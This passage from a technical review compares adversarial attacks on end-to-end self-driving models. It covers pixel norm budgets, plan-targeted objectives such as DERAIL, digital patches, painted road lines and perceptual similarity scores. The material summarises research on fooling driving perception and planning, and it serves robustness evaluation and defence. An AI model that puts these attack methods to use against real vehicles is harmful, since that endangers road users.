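The same trade-off is more extreme on VAD. Training on L1 PGD raised its error without an attack from 0.73 to 1.27 metres, and L1 PGD then added only 0.05 metres. The original model's error under L1 PGD was 1.11 metres, so the trained model planned worse without an attack than the original did under attack. The small effect of the attack isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, since a planner that made less use of its cameras would also change its plans little when the images changed.

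On image classifiers, protection against L-infinity attacks carries over much less well to L1 attacks. Croce and Hein ran an L1 version of AutoAttack on two classifiers with the same architecture. The one trained against L2 attacks kept 26.9 per cent accuracy, and the one trained against L-infinity attacks kept 4.9 per cent. A smaller classifier they trained with L1-APGD kept 60.3 per cent. Driving models may behave differently, but L1 PGD may also have been too weak to expose the same vulnerability in UniAD.

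A weak search can also undermine adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a classifier against ten-step SLIDE, it continued to resist SLIDE, but its accuracy under L1-APGD fell almost to zero. The classifier had learned to withstand the particular perturbations that SLIDE produced. Training with ten-step L1-APGD avoided this.

Some of the UniAD results are consistent with a similar problem. The version trained on L1 PGD had a planning error of 1.31 metres under FGSM, lower than its 1.41 metres without any attack. Yet MI-FGSM, with the same L-infinity limit as FGSM, raised the error to 2.44 metres, and AutoAttack raised it to 2.68, more than on the original model. Training on single-step FGSM also worked about as well as training on L-infinity PGD, or better, which makes it doubtful that the PGD used in training was a strong search. Zhang and colleagues don't give the budgets or the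 number of steps for these versions, so too little training is also a possible explanation.

### Whether better searches would close the gap

Better searches strengthen L-infinity attacks too, so improving every attack might leave the ranking unchanged. *AttackBench* reports, for example, that on ImageNet classifiers the original APGD averaged 39.1 under L-infinity, while another library's version, with a different default loss, averaged 97. Replacing only the L1 and L2 searches in a driving test would instead bias the comparison in their favor.

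The gap on UniAD is also large. If better searches doubled the damage from L1 and L2 PGD and nothing else changed, the planning errors would be 2.04 and 2.16 metres, still below the 2.18 metres from single-step FGSM. On VAD there is no such gap, because L1 and L2 PGD already did more damage than L-infinity PGD.

With fully matched budgets, a perfect L1 search could never do worse than an L-infinity search. Any remaining gap would show that harmful L1 perturbations are harder to find, which would still matter to an attacker with limited computing time. On classifiers, though, good L1 searches do find them. In *AttackBench*, the best L1 attack on ImageNet averaged 98, close to the 99.2 of the best L-infinity attack. These classifier results suggest that part of the gap on UniAD comes from the search, but they can't show how much.

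### A fair comparison

For a fair comparison on driving models, researchers first need to state the pixel scale, whether they add the perturbation before or after resizing, and whether one budget covers a single image or all six. They can then calculate matching L1 and L2 budgets from the number of values the attack can change.

Researchers should use the same loss for every attack, preferably one that measures damage to the plan, and report the loss each attack reached alongside the planning error. If an attack reaches a high loss but the plan hardly changes, the problem is the objective. The problem is the search if the loss stays low when another attack under the same budget raises it further.

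Each norm also needs a suitable search algorithm, such as L1-APGD for L1 and APGD for the other two, with step sizes tuned on separate driving scenes. A search may not have finished after five steps, so researchers can double the number of steps until the loss stops rising. They can also give each norm the same number of passes through the model and keep the image with the highest loss from each run. A multi-step attack has failed if it reaches a lower loss than FGSM under the same perturbation budget, and any attack has failed if its loss falls when that budget grows.

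When the budgets are matched, a finished L-infinity perturbation also fits within the L1 and L2 budgets, so researchers can further check the L1 and L2 attacks by starting their searches from it. As long as each search keeps the highest-loss image it finds, neither can end with a lower loss than the L-infinity attack. If the same searches reach much lower losses from their usual starting points, the earlier results from those points were too weak to support a ranking of the norms.

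Testing each norm at several budgets would produce a curve of planning error against budget, from changes too small to matter up to the point where the damage levels off. The curves would show whether attacks under one norm do more damage throughout the range or only at one chosen limit. Readers could also compare the norms at equal total change, equal peak change or any other match they consider fair. *AttackBench* measures the area under such curves for classifiers. Planning has no single point at which an attack succeeds, but researchers could record the smallest budget that moves the planned path by a set distance, such as one metre.

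This doesn't have to take more computation than the existing tests. With five steps and five restarts, Zhang and colleagues' four named multi-step attacks take 100 pairs of forward and backward passes per frame, or about 600,000 pairs over the full nuScenes validation split of roughly 6,000 frames. Testing three norms at five budgets, with 100 steps each, takes 1,500 pairs per frame, or 450,000 on a random sample of 300 frames, plus the computation for tuning.

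## The case that the attack's objective matters more than its norm

FGSM and PGD both work by increasing a loss, but the comparison of norms on UniAD, VAD and ST-P3 doesn't specify which loss its image attacks used. The choice of loss could matter more than the norm. An attack that mainly raises the tracking loss may use its whole perturbation budget on errors that hardly affect the planned path, while an attack on the plan itself might send the car off the road with the same budget.

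### How an attack can ruin detection and leave the plan intact

A tracking loss counts errors on every object in view. An attack can raise this loss as much by hiding a parked car behind the vehicle as by hiding the lorry in front, although only the lorry affects the plan. The planner may also respond to vehicles that the tracker has missed, as UniAD's planner did in Hu and colleagues' example.

The gradients of the two losses can also point in different directions. Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient of the tracking loss is (5, −4, 1) and the gradient of the planning loss is (1, 2, 3). Under the linear approximation, an L-infinity attack with budget ε has these effects:

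| Loss attacked | Perturbation | Rise in tracking loss | Rise in planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | (ε, −ε, ε) | 10ε | 2ε |
| Planning | (ε, ε, ε) | 2ε | 6ε |
| Sum of both | (ε, −ε, ε) | 10ε | 2ε |

The attack on tracking does only a third as much damage to the plan as a direct attack on planning. Attacking the sum of the two losses does no more damage, because the tracking gradient is larger at the one pixel value where the two gradients have opposite signs. An attack on the total loss of a model like UniAD can therefore mostly target whichever module has the steepest loss.

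### Task-directed and plan-directed noise

*RobustE2E* tests this on UniAD by adding noise in one place at a time, either to the camera images or to one of four internal connections: tracking to motion forecasting, mapping to motion forecasting, motion forecasting to occupancy prediction, and motion forecasting to planning. The researchers computed two kinds of noise for each place. Task-directed noise raised the loss of a nearby module, which was tracking for the images and the receiving module for each connection, while plan-directed noise raised the planning loss. The two objectives are identical on the connection into the planner, so only the other four places can show a difference.

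Task-directed noise did more damage to the intermediate modules. It raised the motion forecasting error by an average of 2.32 metres, compared with 0.19 metres for plan-directed noise. Plan-directed noise, however, did more damage to the plan itself. The difference was clearest when the researchers added noise to the images or to the connection from tracking to motion forecasting. They plot the planning errors but don't give the differences in metres.

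The tracking scores suggest that the plan-directed image noise also degraded tracking. AMOTA was 0.576 without an attack, and image noise reduced it by an average of 0.569. If that average covers both objectives, plan-directed noise must have reduced AMOTA by at least 0.562, because the score cannot fall below zero. Tracking would then have collapsed under both objectives, even though one did more damage to the plan.

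The effect on each module also depended on where the noise was added. Image noise damaged motion forecasting and occupancy prediction more than noise on the connection from tracking to motion forecasting did, but it damaged the plan less. Noise on the connection into occupancy prediction hurt that module without a matching rise in planning error. Its effect was slightly clearer on the collision rate, which UniAD uses predicted occupancy to reduce.

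### Attacking every module at once

The benchmark's module-wise attack adds noise to the images and the model's internal connections at the same time. In each of five steps, it runs the whole model with the current noise, adds up the losses of all the tasks, and uses the gradient of that sum to update all the noise. The researchers chose the sum because damaging one task did not reliably damage the plan, and they wanted an attack balanced across tasks.

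The module-wise attack raised planning error to 2.68 metres on UniAD and 5.46 metres on ST-P3, with collision rates of 1.52 per cent and 6.67 per cent. Ordinary image attacks raised planning error to at most 2.41 metres on UniAD and 3.37 metres on ST-P3. But MI-FGSM, which changed only the images, gave UniAD a higher collision rate than the module-wise attack did, at 1.98 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues later compared three objectives for this kind of attack on UniAD and VAD. Their module-wise version again raises the sum of all the losses. In the sub-loss version, the noise at each module raises the loss of the nearest task. In the plan-targeted version, all the noise raises the planning loss. All three versions limited the noise to 0.2 per module and ran for five steps. The plan-targeted attack damaged the plan most, followed by the module-wise attack, and the sub-loss attack did much less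 damage than either.

Zhang and colleagues report that their adversarial training reduced UniAD's planning error under the plan-targeted attack by 3.49 metres, or 58 per cent, so the error before training must have been about 6 metres. In the same paper, the strongest image attack, AutoAttack, raised UniAD's error to only 2.55 metres.

Raising the planning loss alone was the best objective for an attack, but training UniAD on that noise made it less robust than training it on noise that raised the summed loss of all its modules. Training against errors in every module may make the model more robust to attacks that enter through any of them.

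### Unequal access

To add noise inside a model, an attacker must alter the data its modules exchange while it runs. This takes more access than changing the camera images, and someone who can rewrite the planner's input might be able to replace its output too. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker can change only the images.

The budgets aren't comparable either. *RobustE2E* reused the image limit of 0.2 for noise on internal features because no limit had been established for them. A change of 0.2 spans the whole range of a feature that normally varies between −0.1 and 0.1, but it is negligible for one that varies between −50 and 50. The module-wise attack can also add this internal noise on top of the full image change allowed to the ordinary attacks. The higher planning errors it causes are therefore poor evidence that its objective was better.

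This objection doesn't apply when the attacks being compared have the same access. Zhang and colleagues' three attacks changed the same data under the same limits, so the differences between them come from the objective. However, much of the plan-targeted attack's strength may come from noise added directly to the planner's input, and an attacker who can change only images might gain less from the same objective. The image-noise tests in *RobustE2E* avoid this problem, and the planning loss was the better target in those tests too.

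### Planners that choose from a list of paths

A test from 2026 gives much more detail on image attacks. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, introduced an attack called DERAIL and compared it with three other attacks on four planners. These planners score a set of candidate paths and output the one with the highest score:

- **DiffusionDrive** starts from 20 standard paths, refines them in two steps and scores the results.
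- **GTRS-DP** scores 4,096 paths by how closely they resemble human driving.
- **GTRS-Aug** scores 8,192 paths, and also predicts whether each would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or make good progress.
- **GTRS-Dense** uses the same kinds of prediction as GTRS-Aug on 16,384 paths.

A planner that picks the highest-scoring path from a list can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose it scores a path that brakes behind a lorry at 2.00 and a path that doesn't brake at 1.90. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 changes them to 1.94 and 1.96, so the planner switches to the path that hits the lorry. A model that outputs its waypoints directly might have moved them only slightly under the same perturbation.

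The safety predictions in GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense don't rule this out, because each planner computes them from the same perturbed images. None of the four planners has a separate geometric check that could reject an unsafe path after the planner chooses it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one.

The paper also offers a proof that a path switch becomes possible when the image features change enough relative to the gap between the scores. It presents this threshold as sufficient for a switch, but the proof relies on an upper limit on how fast scores can change, so it rules out a switch below the threshold without guaranteeing one above it. The paper gives no measured score gaps, so the evidence that the gaps are small is the success of the attacks.

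### DERAIL and its baselines

All four attacks changed the front camera's image and left the two side cameras' images alone. Each had an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and took 20 PGD steps of 2 levels, enough to reach the limit several times over. The attacks added the perturbation to the original image, before it was cropped and resized. The tests used recordings from about half of NAVSIM's test set.

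The attacks differed mainly in their objectives:

- **Untargeted PGD** raises the planner's training loss, which combines errors in the path, the map and the detection of other road users.
- **The encoder attack** pushes the image features as far as possible from their original values.
- **DP-Attacker**, which other researchers designed for robot arms, raises the loss that the planner minimises in training, including the random noise that training adds to candidate paths.
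- **DERAIL** raises a loss with three terms, which reward fast, straight driving, sideways drift and abrupt braking.

DERAIL's loss uses only the planned path, not the positions of other vehicles, so any collision is a side effect of pushing the car towards reckless driving.

NAVSIM's main score, the PDM score, runs from 0 to 1. It combines progress, comfort, driving direction and time to collision, then multiplies the result by separate checks for collisions and leaving the drivable area. The table gives the percentage fall in this score, followed by the collision rate.

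| Attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 1.0% | 0 / 11.3% | 0 / 9.5% | 0 / 7.9% |
| Untargeted PGD | 15.9% / 9.1% | 46.0% / 29.8% | 45.0% / 30.7% | 16.8% / 8.0% |
| Encoder attack | −0.1% / 1.0% | 20.4% / 16.0% | 23.1% / 11.2% | 19.1% / 5.7% |
| DP-Attacker | 34.2% / 21.0% | 24.3% / 17.9% | 44.7% / 30.8% | 16.4% / 7.5% |
| DERAIL | 60.0% / 38.4% | 80.1% / 50.7% | 72.9% / 45.0% | 39.8% / 25.8% |

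DERAIL lowered the score by 39.8 to 80.1 per cent and raised collision rates to between 25.8 and 50.7 per cent, the worst results on every planner. The paper's conclusion gives a top collision rate of 60.4 per cent, but the results give that figure as GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

On GTRS-Dense, DERAIL more than tripled the collision rate. None of the other attacks noticeably raised it, and the encoder attack and DP-Attacker lowered it slightly. All four attacks raised the off-road rate by a similar amount, from 1 per cent to between 10 and 11 per cent, so DERAIL's advantage on this planner came from causing more collisions.

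The encoder attack on DiffusionDrive seems to disturb the features without harming the plan. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the short refinement process lets the planner recover, but the cause may be simpler. The attack tries to increase the distance from the original features, which is zero at the original image, so a search that starts there has no useful gradient to follow. The paper doesn't say where this attack starts.

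### How far the comparison isolates the objective

All four attacks use the same budget, number of steps and camera, but a few other settings differ. DP-Attacker starts from random noise and runs the planner in training mode, while DERAIL starts from the original image and runs the planner in inference mode. Untargeted PGD is the fairest comparison because it shares both of these settings with DERAIL. DERAIL lowered the score by 44 percentage points more than untargeted PGD did on DiffusionDrive, 34 more on GTRS-DP, 28 more on GTRS-Aug and 23 more on GTRS-Dense.

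Part of this lead comes from the choice of score. Bouzidi and colleagues designed the three terms of DERAIL's loss to match what the PDM score penalises, so DERAIL came close to optimising the score used to evaluate it. That supports the view that objectives matter, but a different score might show a smaller lead. The team also didn't test an attack that only moves the planned path as far as possible from its original position, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from attacking the plan and how much from pushing it towards specific kinds of bad driving.

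The paper's success rates are much less informative than the drops in score. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the score at all, and the rates appear to be per recording rather than per scene. The encoder attack succeeded 44 per cent of the time on DiffusionDrive, even though that model's average score rose slightly.

Bouzidi and colleagues also compared the attacks' gradients with the gradient of a separate loss that rewards collisions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recordings. DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07, so its steps had almost no consistent tendency to cause collisions. The tracking and planning gradients in the three-pixel example above have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

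Removing terms from DERAIL's loss changed the kind of damage the attack did. Without the term for fast, straight driving, GTRS-Dense's collision rate under attack fell from 48.7 to 17.7 per cent. Without the term for sideways drift, DiffusionDrive's off-road rate fell from 40.5 to 3.8 per cent. Removing the braking term raised the collision rate on three of the four planners, probably because braking works against driving fast into obstacles. The collision rates without an attack are all multiples of 1/79, so these tests seem to have used only 79 scenes, and small differences between the results are unreliable.

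### Budget, steps and cameras

On GTRS-Aug, DERAIL's collision rate rose from 30.4 per cent with a budget of 2 levels to 44.9 per cent with 4 and 50.6 per cent with 8. It reached 54.4 per cent with 16 levels and stayed there with 32. More steps also raised the collision rate, from 31.7 per cent after 5 steps to 60.8 per cent after 50.

DERAIL with a budget of 2 levels did about as much damage as untargeted PGD with a budget of 8. The collision rate was 30.4 per cent under DERAIL and 30.7 per cent under PGD, and the PDM scores were 0.48 and 0.46 respectively. The two results come from different sets of scenes, so the match is approximate. Still, changing the objective seems to have had about the same effect as quadrupling the budget.

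The choice of camera mattered as much as the objective on some planners. The table shows the fall in PDM score when the researchers attacked each camera separately with DERAIL:

| Camera attacked | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 51.2% | 19.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Front | 57.8% | 73.8% | 65.1% | 46.6% |
| Right | 50.3% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.1% |

DiffusionDrive was almost as vulnerable through its side cameras as through the front one. The GTRS planners depended far more on the front camera, so an attack concentrated on the side images would have made them look robust.

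Bouzidi and colleagues also computed a single perturbation to use on every frame. It lowered the score by 28 to 76 per cent across the four planners, compared with 47 to 74 per cent for attacks computed separately for each frame of the same recordings. The single perturbation did slightly more damage on GTRS-DP, which suggests that the 20-step search on individual frames missed some stronger perturbations.

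### Patches

The researchers also used DERAIL's loss to compute a patch, which they pasted digitally onto the nearest suitable vehicle in each image. The patch was half as high and half as wide as the vehicle's outline. Its pixels could take any colour, so it had no L-infinity limit below the full pixel range. The same patch had to work across different scenes.

On one recording, the patch raised collision rates from 8–17 per cent to 25–33 per cent. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so the recording probably had only 12 scenes and each increase is one to three extra collisions. A patch of random colours caused one extra collision for DiffusionDrive and none for the other planners.

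The results across all the recordings are more reliable:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch | Fall in PDM score, DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The patch clearly affected DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but had little effect on GTRS-DP, the planner that pixel-wide attacks degraded most. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the patches as a realistic physical threat, but they tested only digital images, so the results don't include the effects of printing, lighting or a real camera.

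The patches can't be used to compare norms either, because they differ from the pixel-wide attacks in area, in peak change and in having to work on many scenes. Any of these differences could explain why the patches did less damage.

### Steering and speed together

*UniAda* attacks two outputs of a driving model at once, steering and acceleration. Its attack computes one perturbation for a whole driving video and adjusts the weight on each objective during the computation to keep the two balanced. *UniAda* tests the attack on 14 videos of simulated and real city driving, with three models that output controls directly.

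The attack changed steering by an average of 29.2 degrees on CILRS, 25.6 on CILR and 3.54 on MotionTransformer. These changes were larger than those from DeepManeuver, an earlier attack on steering alone, by 6.6, 8.6 and 2.93 degrees respectively. Among the attacks that had both objectives, including FGSM, it had the largest average effect in almost all cases. It changed speed by an average of 11 to 22 kilometres per hour, depending on the model.

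These results are weaker evidence for the importance of the objective than they seem. FGSM also had both objectives, so a missing objective can't explain why it did worse. DeepManeuver attacked only steering, and a perfect search for steering errors would do at least as well on steering as a search that must also change the speed. The new attack's lead must therefore come partly from a better search or from other differences in design.

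A better test is the comparison with UniEqual, a version of the same method that gives the two objectives fixed, equal weights. The adaptive weights produced a statistically significant improvement over UniEqual in most cases. How an attack balances its objectives can therefore affect the result even when the objectives stay the same.

### Objectives and norms in the same test

DERAIL shows that the objective can make a large difference under a single L-infinity budget. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't test L1 or L2 budgets, so their results can't show whether the objective matters more than the norm. Zhang and colleagues compared norms for image attacks, but not objectives. The two sets of results also can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues measured planning error in metres, while DERAIL measured falls in PDM score on different planners.

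The two choices may not be separable. The three-pixel example gives the following rises in planning loss when the L2 and L1 budgets match the L-infinity budget:

| Loss attacked | L-infinity, budget ε | L2, budget 1.73ε | L1, budget 3ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2ε | 0 | 3ε |
| Planning | 6ε | 6.48ε | 9ε |

The L2 attack doesn't affect the plan and looks much weaker than the L-infinity attack when both raise the tracking loss, but it is slightly stronger when both raise the planning loss. A researcher who tested only the tracking loss would blame the L2 norm for a weakness that comes from the objective.

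L2 PGD's small effect on UniAD's plan could have a similar cause, since the attack considerably damaged tracking and motion forecasting. To test this, researchers would need to attack the same planner under each norm, once with a tracking loss and once with a planning loss. If L2 PGD matched L-infinity PGD only under the planning loss, the earlier ranking would reflect the objective more than the norm.

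## The case against judging attacks by pixel norms

Comparing attacks at equal norms is only useful if the norm limits something that matters. Two perturbations with identical norms can look completely different, which weakens the argument researchers often use to justify a small budget, that people won't notice the perturbation. Using a norm budget also means assuming that the attacker has access to every pixel of the camera feed, which an attacker at the roadside doesn't have.

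### Norms and what people notice

A norm ignores where the changed values are and how they relate to their neighbours. An attacker could raise every value in a photograph by 20, or choose at random whether to raise or lower each value by 20. Both changes have the same L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, but the first makes the photograph slightly lighter and the second covers it in speckle.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) captures some of this difference. It compares the brightness and pattern of an original image with those of the altered one:

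SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂))

Here μ and μ′ are the average pixel values of the two images, v and v′ are their variances, and s is the covariance, which measures how closely their patterns match. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually calculates the score in small windows and averages the results.

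The following scores are for image regions with an average value of 100, leaving out the constants:

| Region | Change to every value | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (standard deviation 20) | up by 20 | 0.98 |
| Smooth (standard deviation 20) | up or down by 20 at random | 0.67 |
| Textured (standard deviation 60) | up or down by 20 at random | 0.95 |

The same speckle lowers SSIM much less in the textured region, just as noise is harder to see on foliage than in a clear sky.

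Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network pretrained on another task. It takes each image's features from several layers of the network and scales them to unit length. It then weights and squares the differences between the two sets of features, averages them over the image and adds up the results from all the layers. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a more noticeable difference.

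### Adversarial Flow Matching

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used both scores to test an attack that has no pixel budget. Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) doesn't add a perturbation to the image directly. It alters a compressed version of the image and generates a new image from the result:

1. An encoder compresses the camera image into a smaller array, called a latent code.
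2. A generative network, which has learned to turn random noise into images, runs backwards for one step to find the noise that corresponds to this code.
3. The attack adds one perturbation to the noise and another to the velocity, the direction in which the network moves the noise towards an image.
4. One forward step and a decoder produce the altered image.
5. The attack uses gradients from the driving model to improve both perturbations, then repeats the process from the third step.

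The attack runs for 50 rounds and takes about 6.7 seconds per image, too slow to alter every frame as a car drives. AFM still uses a norm, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 on each perturbation, but the limit applies inside the generator and doesn't directly restrict the change to any pixel.

AFM's loss rewards changes to the driving model's image features, especially in the lower part of the image, where the road usually is, and in areas where the model's attention is highest. A penalty keeps the spread of values in the latent code close to the original so the image still looks natural. The attacker needs gradients from the model's Transformer (a type of network that relates parts of its input to one another) but not from the planner.

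Zeng and colleagues attacked TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to turn camera images into driving actions. They tested SimLingo in closed loop on ten simulated routes, attacking one frame in ten. Without an attack, it completed every route with no collisions. The table compares AFM with FGSM, PGD and PerC-AL, an attack designed to keep colour changes hard for people to see.

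| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 0.594 | 0.511 |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 0.525 | 0.555 |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 0.237 | 0.922 |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.956 |

AFM's images were much closer to the originals than those from FGSM or PGD. AFM also had the highest off-road rate, but FGSM and PGD caused more collisions, partly because the car got further under those attacks and had more chances to hit something. Dividing collisions by the share of the route completed gives about 6 per full route for FGSM, 9 for AFM, 10 for PGD and 13 for PerC-AL. These figures are rough because they come from only ten routes.

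Route completion can also be misleading. Another attack based on colour changes reduced it to zero by stalling the car at the start, without a collision. Zeng and colleagues reasonably treat this as less dangerous than steering the car off the road.

In open loop, the more visible attack usually did more damage. PGD moved SimLingo's planned path by an average of 6.79 metres in daytime scenes, while AFM moved it by 3.36 metres. On TransFuser, PerC-AL moved the path furthest, by about 6.8 metres, but its SSIM was only about 0.2. On SimLingo by day, its SSIM was 0.973, slightly better than AFM's 0.961. An attack designed to be hard to see can therefore be obvious on some models.

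The comparison doesn't show that AFM is better at equal strength or equal visibility. Zeng and colleagues give no pixel budget for FGSM or PGD, and SSIM scores near 0.5 suggest that the budgets were large. In their tests, raising AFM's limit made it more successful and more visible, so PGD with a smaller budget would probably look cleaner and do less damage. It might still do a lot of damage, as DERAIL did with a budget of only 2 levels. A fairer test would lower PGD's budget until its LPIPS score matched AFM's 0.075, then compare the driving.

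It's also unclear who would notice a perturbation in the camera feed. Passengers look at the road, which hasn't changed, and don't normally see the images the network receives. Visibility would matter if an engineer reviewed the recordings, and SSIM or LPIPS might also help predict whether automated checks would detect the attack. Visibility matters more for a physical object that other drivers can see. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing AFM's perturbations as patches, but they tested the attack only on digital images.

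### What a patch can change

An attacker at the roadside can't adjust millions of pixel values independently. A printed patch or painted line changes only a small part of the image, but it can change that part by as much as the ink and lighting allow. This constraint is closer to an L0 budget, which limits how many values change, than to an L-infinity budget.

A patch of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour channels covers 30,000 values, or 0.7 per cent of a full-size nuScenes image. An L-infinity budget must span the entire pixel range to permit every possible patch of this size, but that budget would also let the attacker replace the whole image.

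Even an L0 budget suits patch attacks poorly, because a patch covers more pixels as the car approaches. Halving the distance to a poster that faces the camera roughly quadruples the number of pixels it covers. The size of the patch in metres, its position and the colours available describe the attacker's limits better than a fixed pixel count.

Xie and colleagues compared patches with whole-image attacks on 3D detectors. Patches that targeted class labels lowered mAP more than whole-image attacks did on most models. But under the nuScenes detection score, the same whole-image attacks did more damage on 11 of the 17 model variants, the patches did more on five, and the two tied on one.

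The researchers computed these patches separately for each image, an advantage a printed patch wouldn't have. They also trained single patches to work across many scenes, each on the detector it would attack, and pasted them onto objects in new scenes. Compared with a random pattern of the same size, the single patches reduced mAP by 70 per cent on FCOS3D, 65 per cent on PGD-Det and 51 per cent on PETR, but by less than 10 per cent on BEVFormer, DETR3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth. Success with a new patch for every image is therefore poor evidence that one printed patch will work, and these tests didn't include the effects of printing or lighting.

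### Painted lines and dirty roads

A physical attack can have very few parameters. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. A single line of fixed size had two parameters, its position and its angle, and two lines that didn't have to be parallel had four. An L-infinity attack on a full-size nuScenes image can adjust more than four million values.

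The researchers judged each pattern by simulating the car driving past it, which took 20 to 40 seconds. They couldn't apply the usual gradient attacks to this process, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which pattern to try next. They tested 400 random patterns, then 600 selected by this method.

The main target was a model that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. The search tried to increase one of three measures, and the choice made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided runs that ended in a collision:

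| Measure the search tried to increase | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles in the chosen direction | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 0% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Sum of absolute changes in steering | 0% | 7.5% | 95.2% |

If an attack makes the car swerve left and the car then corrects to the right, the movements can cancel out in the first measure, but the third counts both. The collision rates don't give the chance that an arbitrary line will cause a crash, because the search had already found which patterns worked. In the left-turn runs with the third measure, the car entered the opposite lane 99.8 per cent of the time.

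Some lines led the car along a route the attacker had chosen, without a collision or other infraction. This worked in 25.9 per cent of attempts to make a car go straight when it should have turned right, but in no attempts to make a car turn left when it should have gone straight. The tests show that simple markings can misdirect an end-to-end model, but these models are much older than UniAD, so the tests don't show how often the markings would misdirect a current one.

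The lines were also easy to see. Boloor and colleagues chose them because they resemble skid marks and construction markings, which drivers tend to ignore. SSIM and LPIPS measure how much an image has changed, not whether the change looks suspicious, so they can't identify this kind of disguise either.

In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues tested OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car centred in its lane, against a road patch that other researchers had designed to look like dirt. In simulation, the patch moved the car more than a metre sideways, into the opposite lane.

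The researchers then limited the share of the patch's pixels that could differ from the colour of the road, in effect an L0 budget within the patch. The car left the road when 50 or 30 per cent of the pixels could change. At 10 per cent it stayed in its lane, but its steering became less stable. The tests covered too few settings to establish a general threshold, but a limit on the share of changed pixels describes the attacker's constraints more directly than an L-infinity budget would.

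OpenPilot combines the lane lines it detects with a separately predicted path, giving more weight to the lane lines when its confidence in them is high. As the car approached the patch, this confidence fell sharply, so the software relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had bent to the left.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), modified the software so that when confidence is low, it switches to a second network that estimates how uncertain each lane line is, then plans and steers more cautiously. They report that this reduced the sideways movement under attack by 55 to 90 per cent. The damage could fall without the patch shrinking because much of the danger came from how the planner used an uncertain prediction.

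### Weather, blur and noise

Ordinary image degradation can change many more pixels than a patch, but nobody has computed it to mislead the model. *RobustE2E* tests 17 types at five levels of severity and groups them into four categories. The noise category consists of random speckle, while digital distortions include compression, pixelation and changes in contrast. The table gives planning error and collision rate for each category:

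| Image degradation | UniAD planning error | UniAD collision rate | ST-P3 planning error | ST-P3 collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| Noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortions | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |

The researchers conclude that these changes are much less of a threat than adversarial attacks. This is broadly true of UniAD, where all four categories caused less planning error than FGSM, MI-FGSM or L-infinity PGD. But on ST-P3, noise caused more planning error and more collisions than any of the five ordinary image attacks. L-infinity PGD had the highest figures of the five, with a planning error of 3.37 metres and a collision rate of 1.15 per cent. Blur also caused a higher collision rate than all five.

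The paper ranks noise and weather as the most harmful categories, but weather caused the least planning error and the fewest collisions on ST-P3, one of the two models tested.

*RobustE2E* doesn't give a norm for any of these changes, so their sizes can't be compared directly with the attacks' limit of 0.2. Random noise must be much larger than a computed perturbation to have the same effect. If all gradient entries are similar in size, the linear approximation predicts that FGSM will change the loss about √n times as much as random noise with the same change per value. For six of ST-P3's resized images, √n is about 1,390.

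Suppose the noise changes each value by 50 levels. If the attack limit of 0.2 means a fifth of a level, the noise is 250 times as large, but FGSM should affect the loss about 5.6 times as much as the noise does. If the limit means 51 levels, FGSM should affect the loss more than a thousand times as much. The damage from noise is therefore easier to explain if the limit was a fifth of a level. This is only weak evidence about the scale, because heavy noise also destroys information in the image, which the linear approximation does not account for.

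On UniAD, all four kinds of degradation caused more planning error than L1 and L2 PGD, though digital distortions only narrowly. This adds to doubts about the budgets and searches behind the L1 and L2 results, because an attack with full access to a model's gradients should be able to do more damage than ordinary blur or bad weather.

Blur also reduced UniAD's tracking score to 0.093, slightly lower than FGSM did, but it added far less planning error. As in the tests of attack objectives, the drop in tracking performance was a poor predictor of planning error.

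### Why norms are still useful

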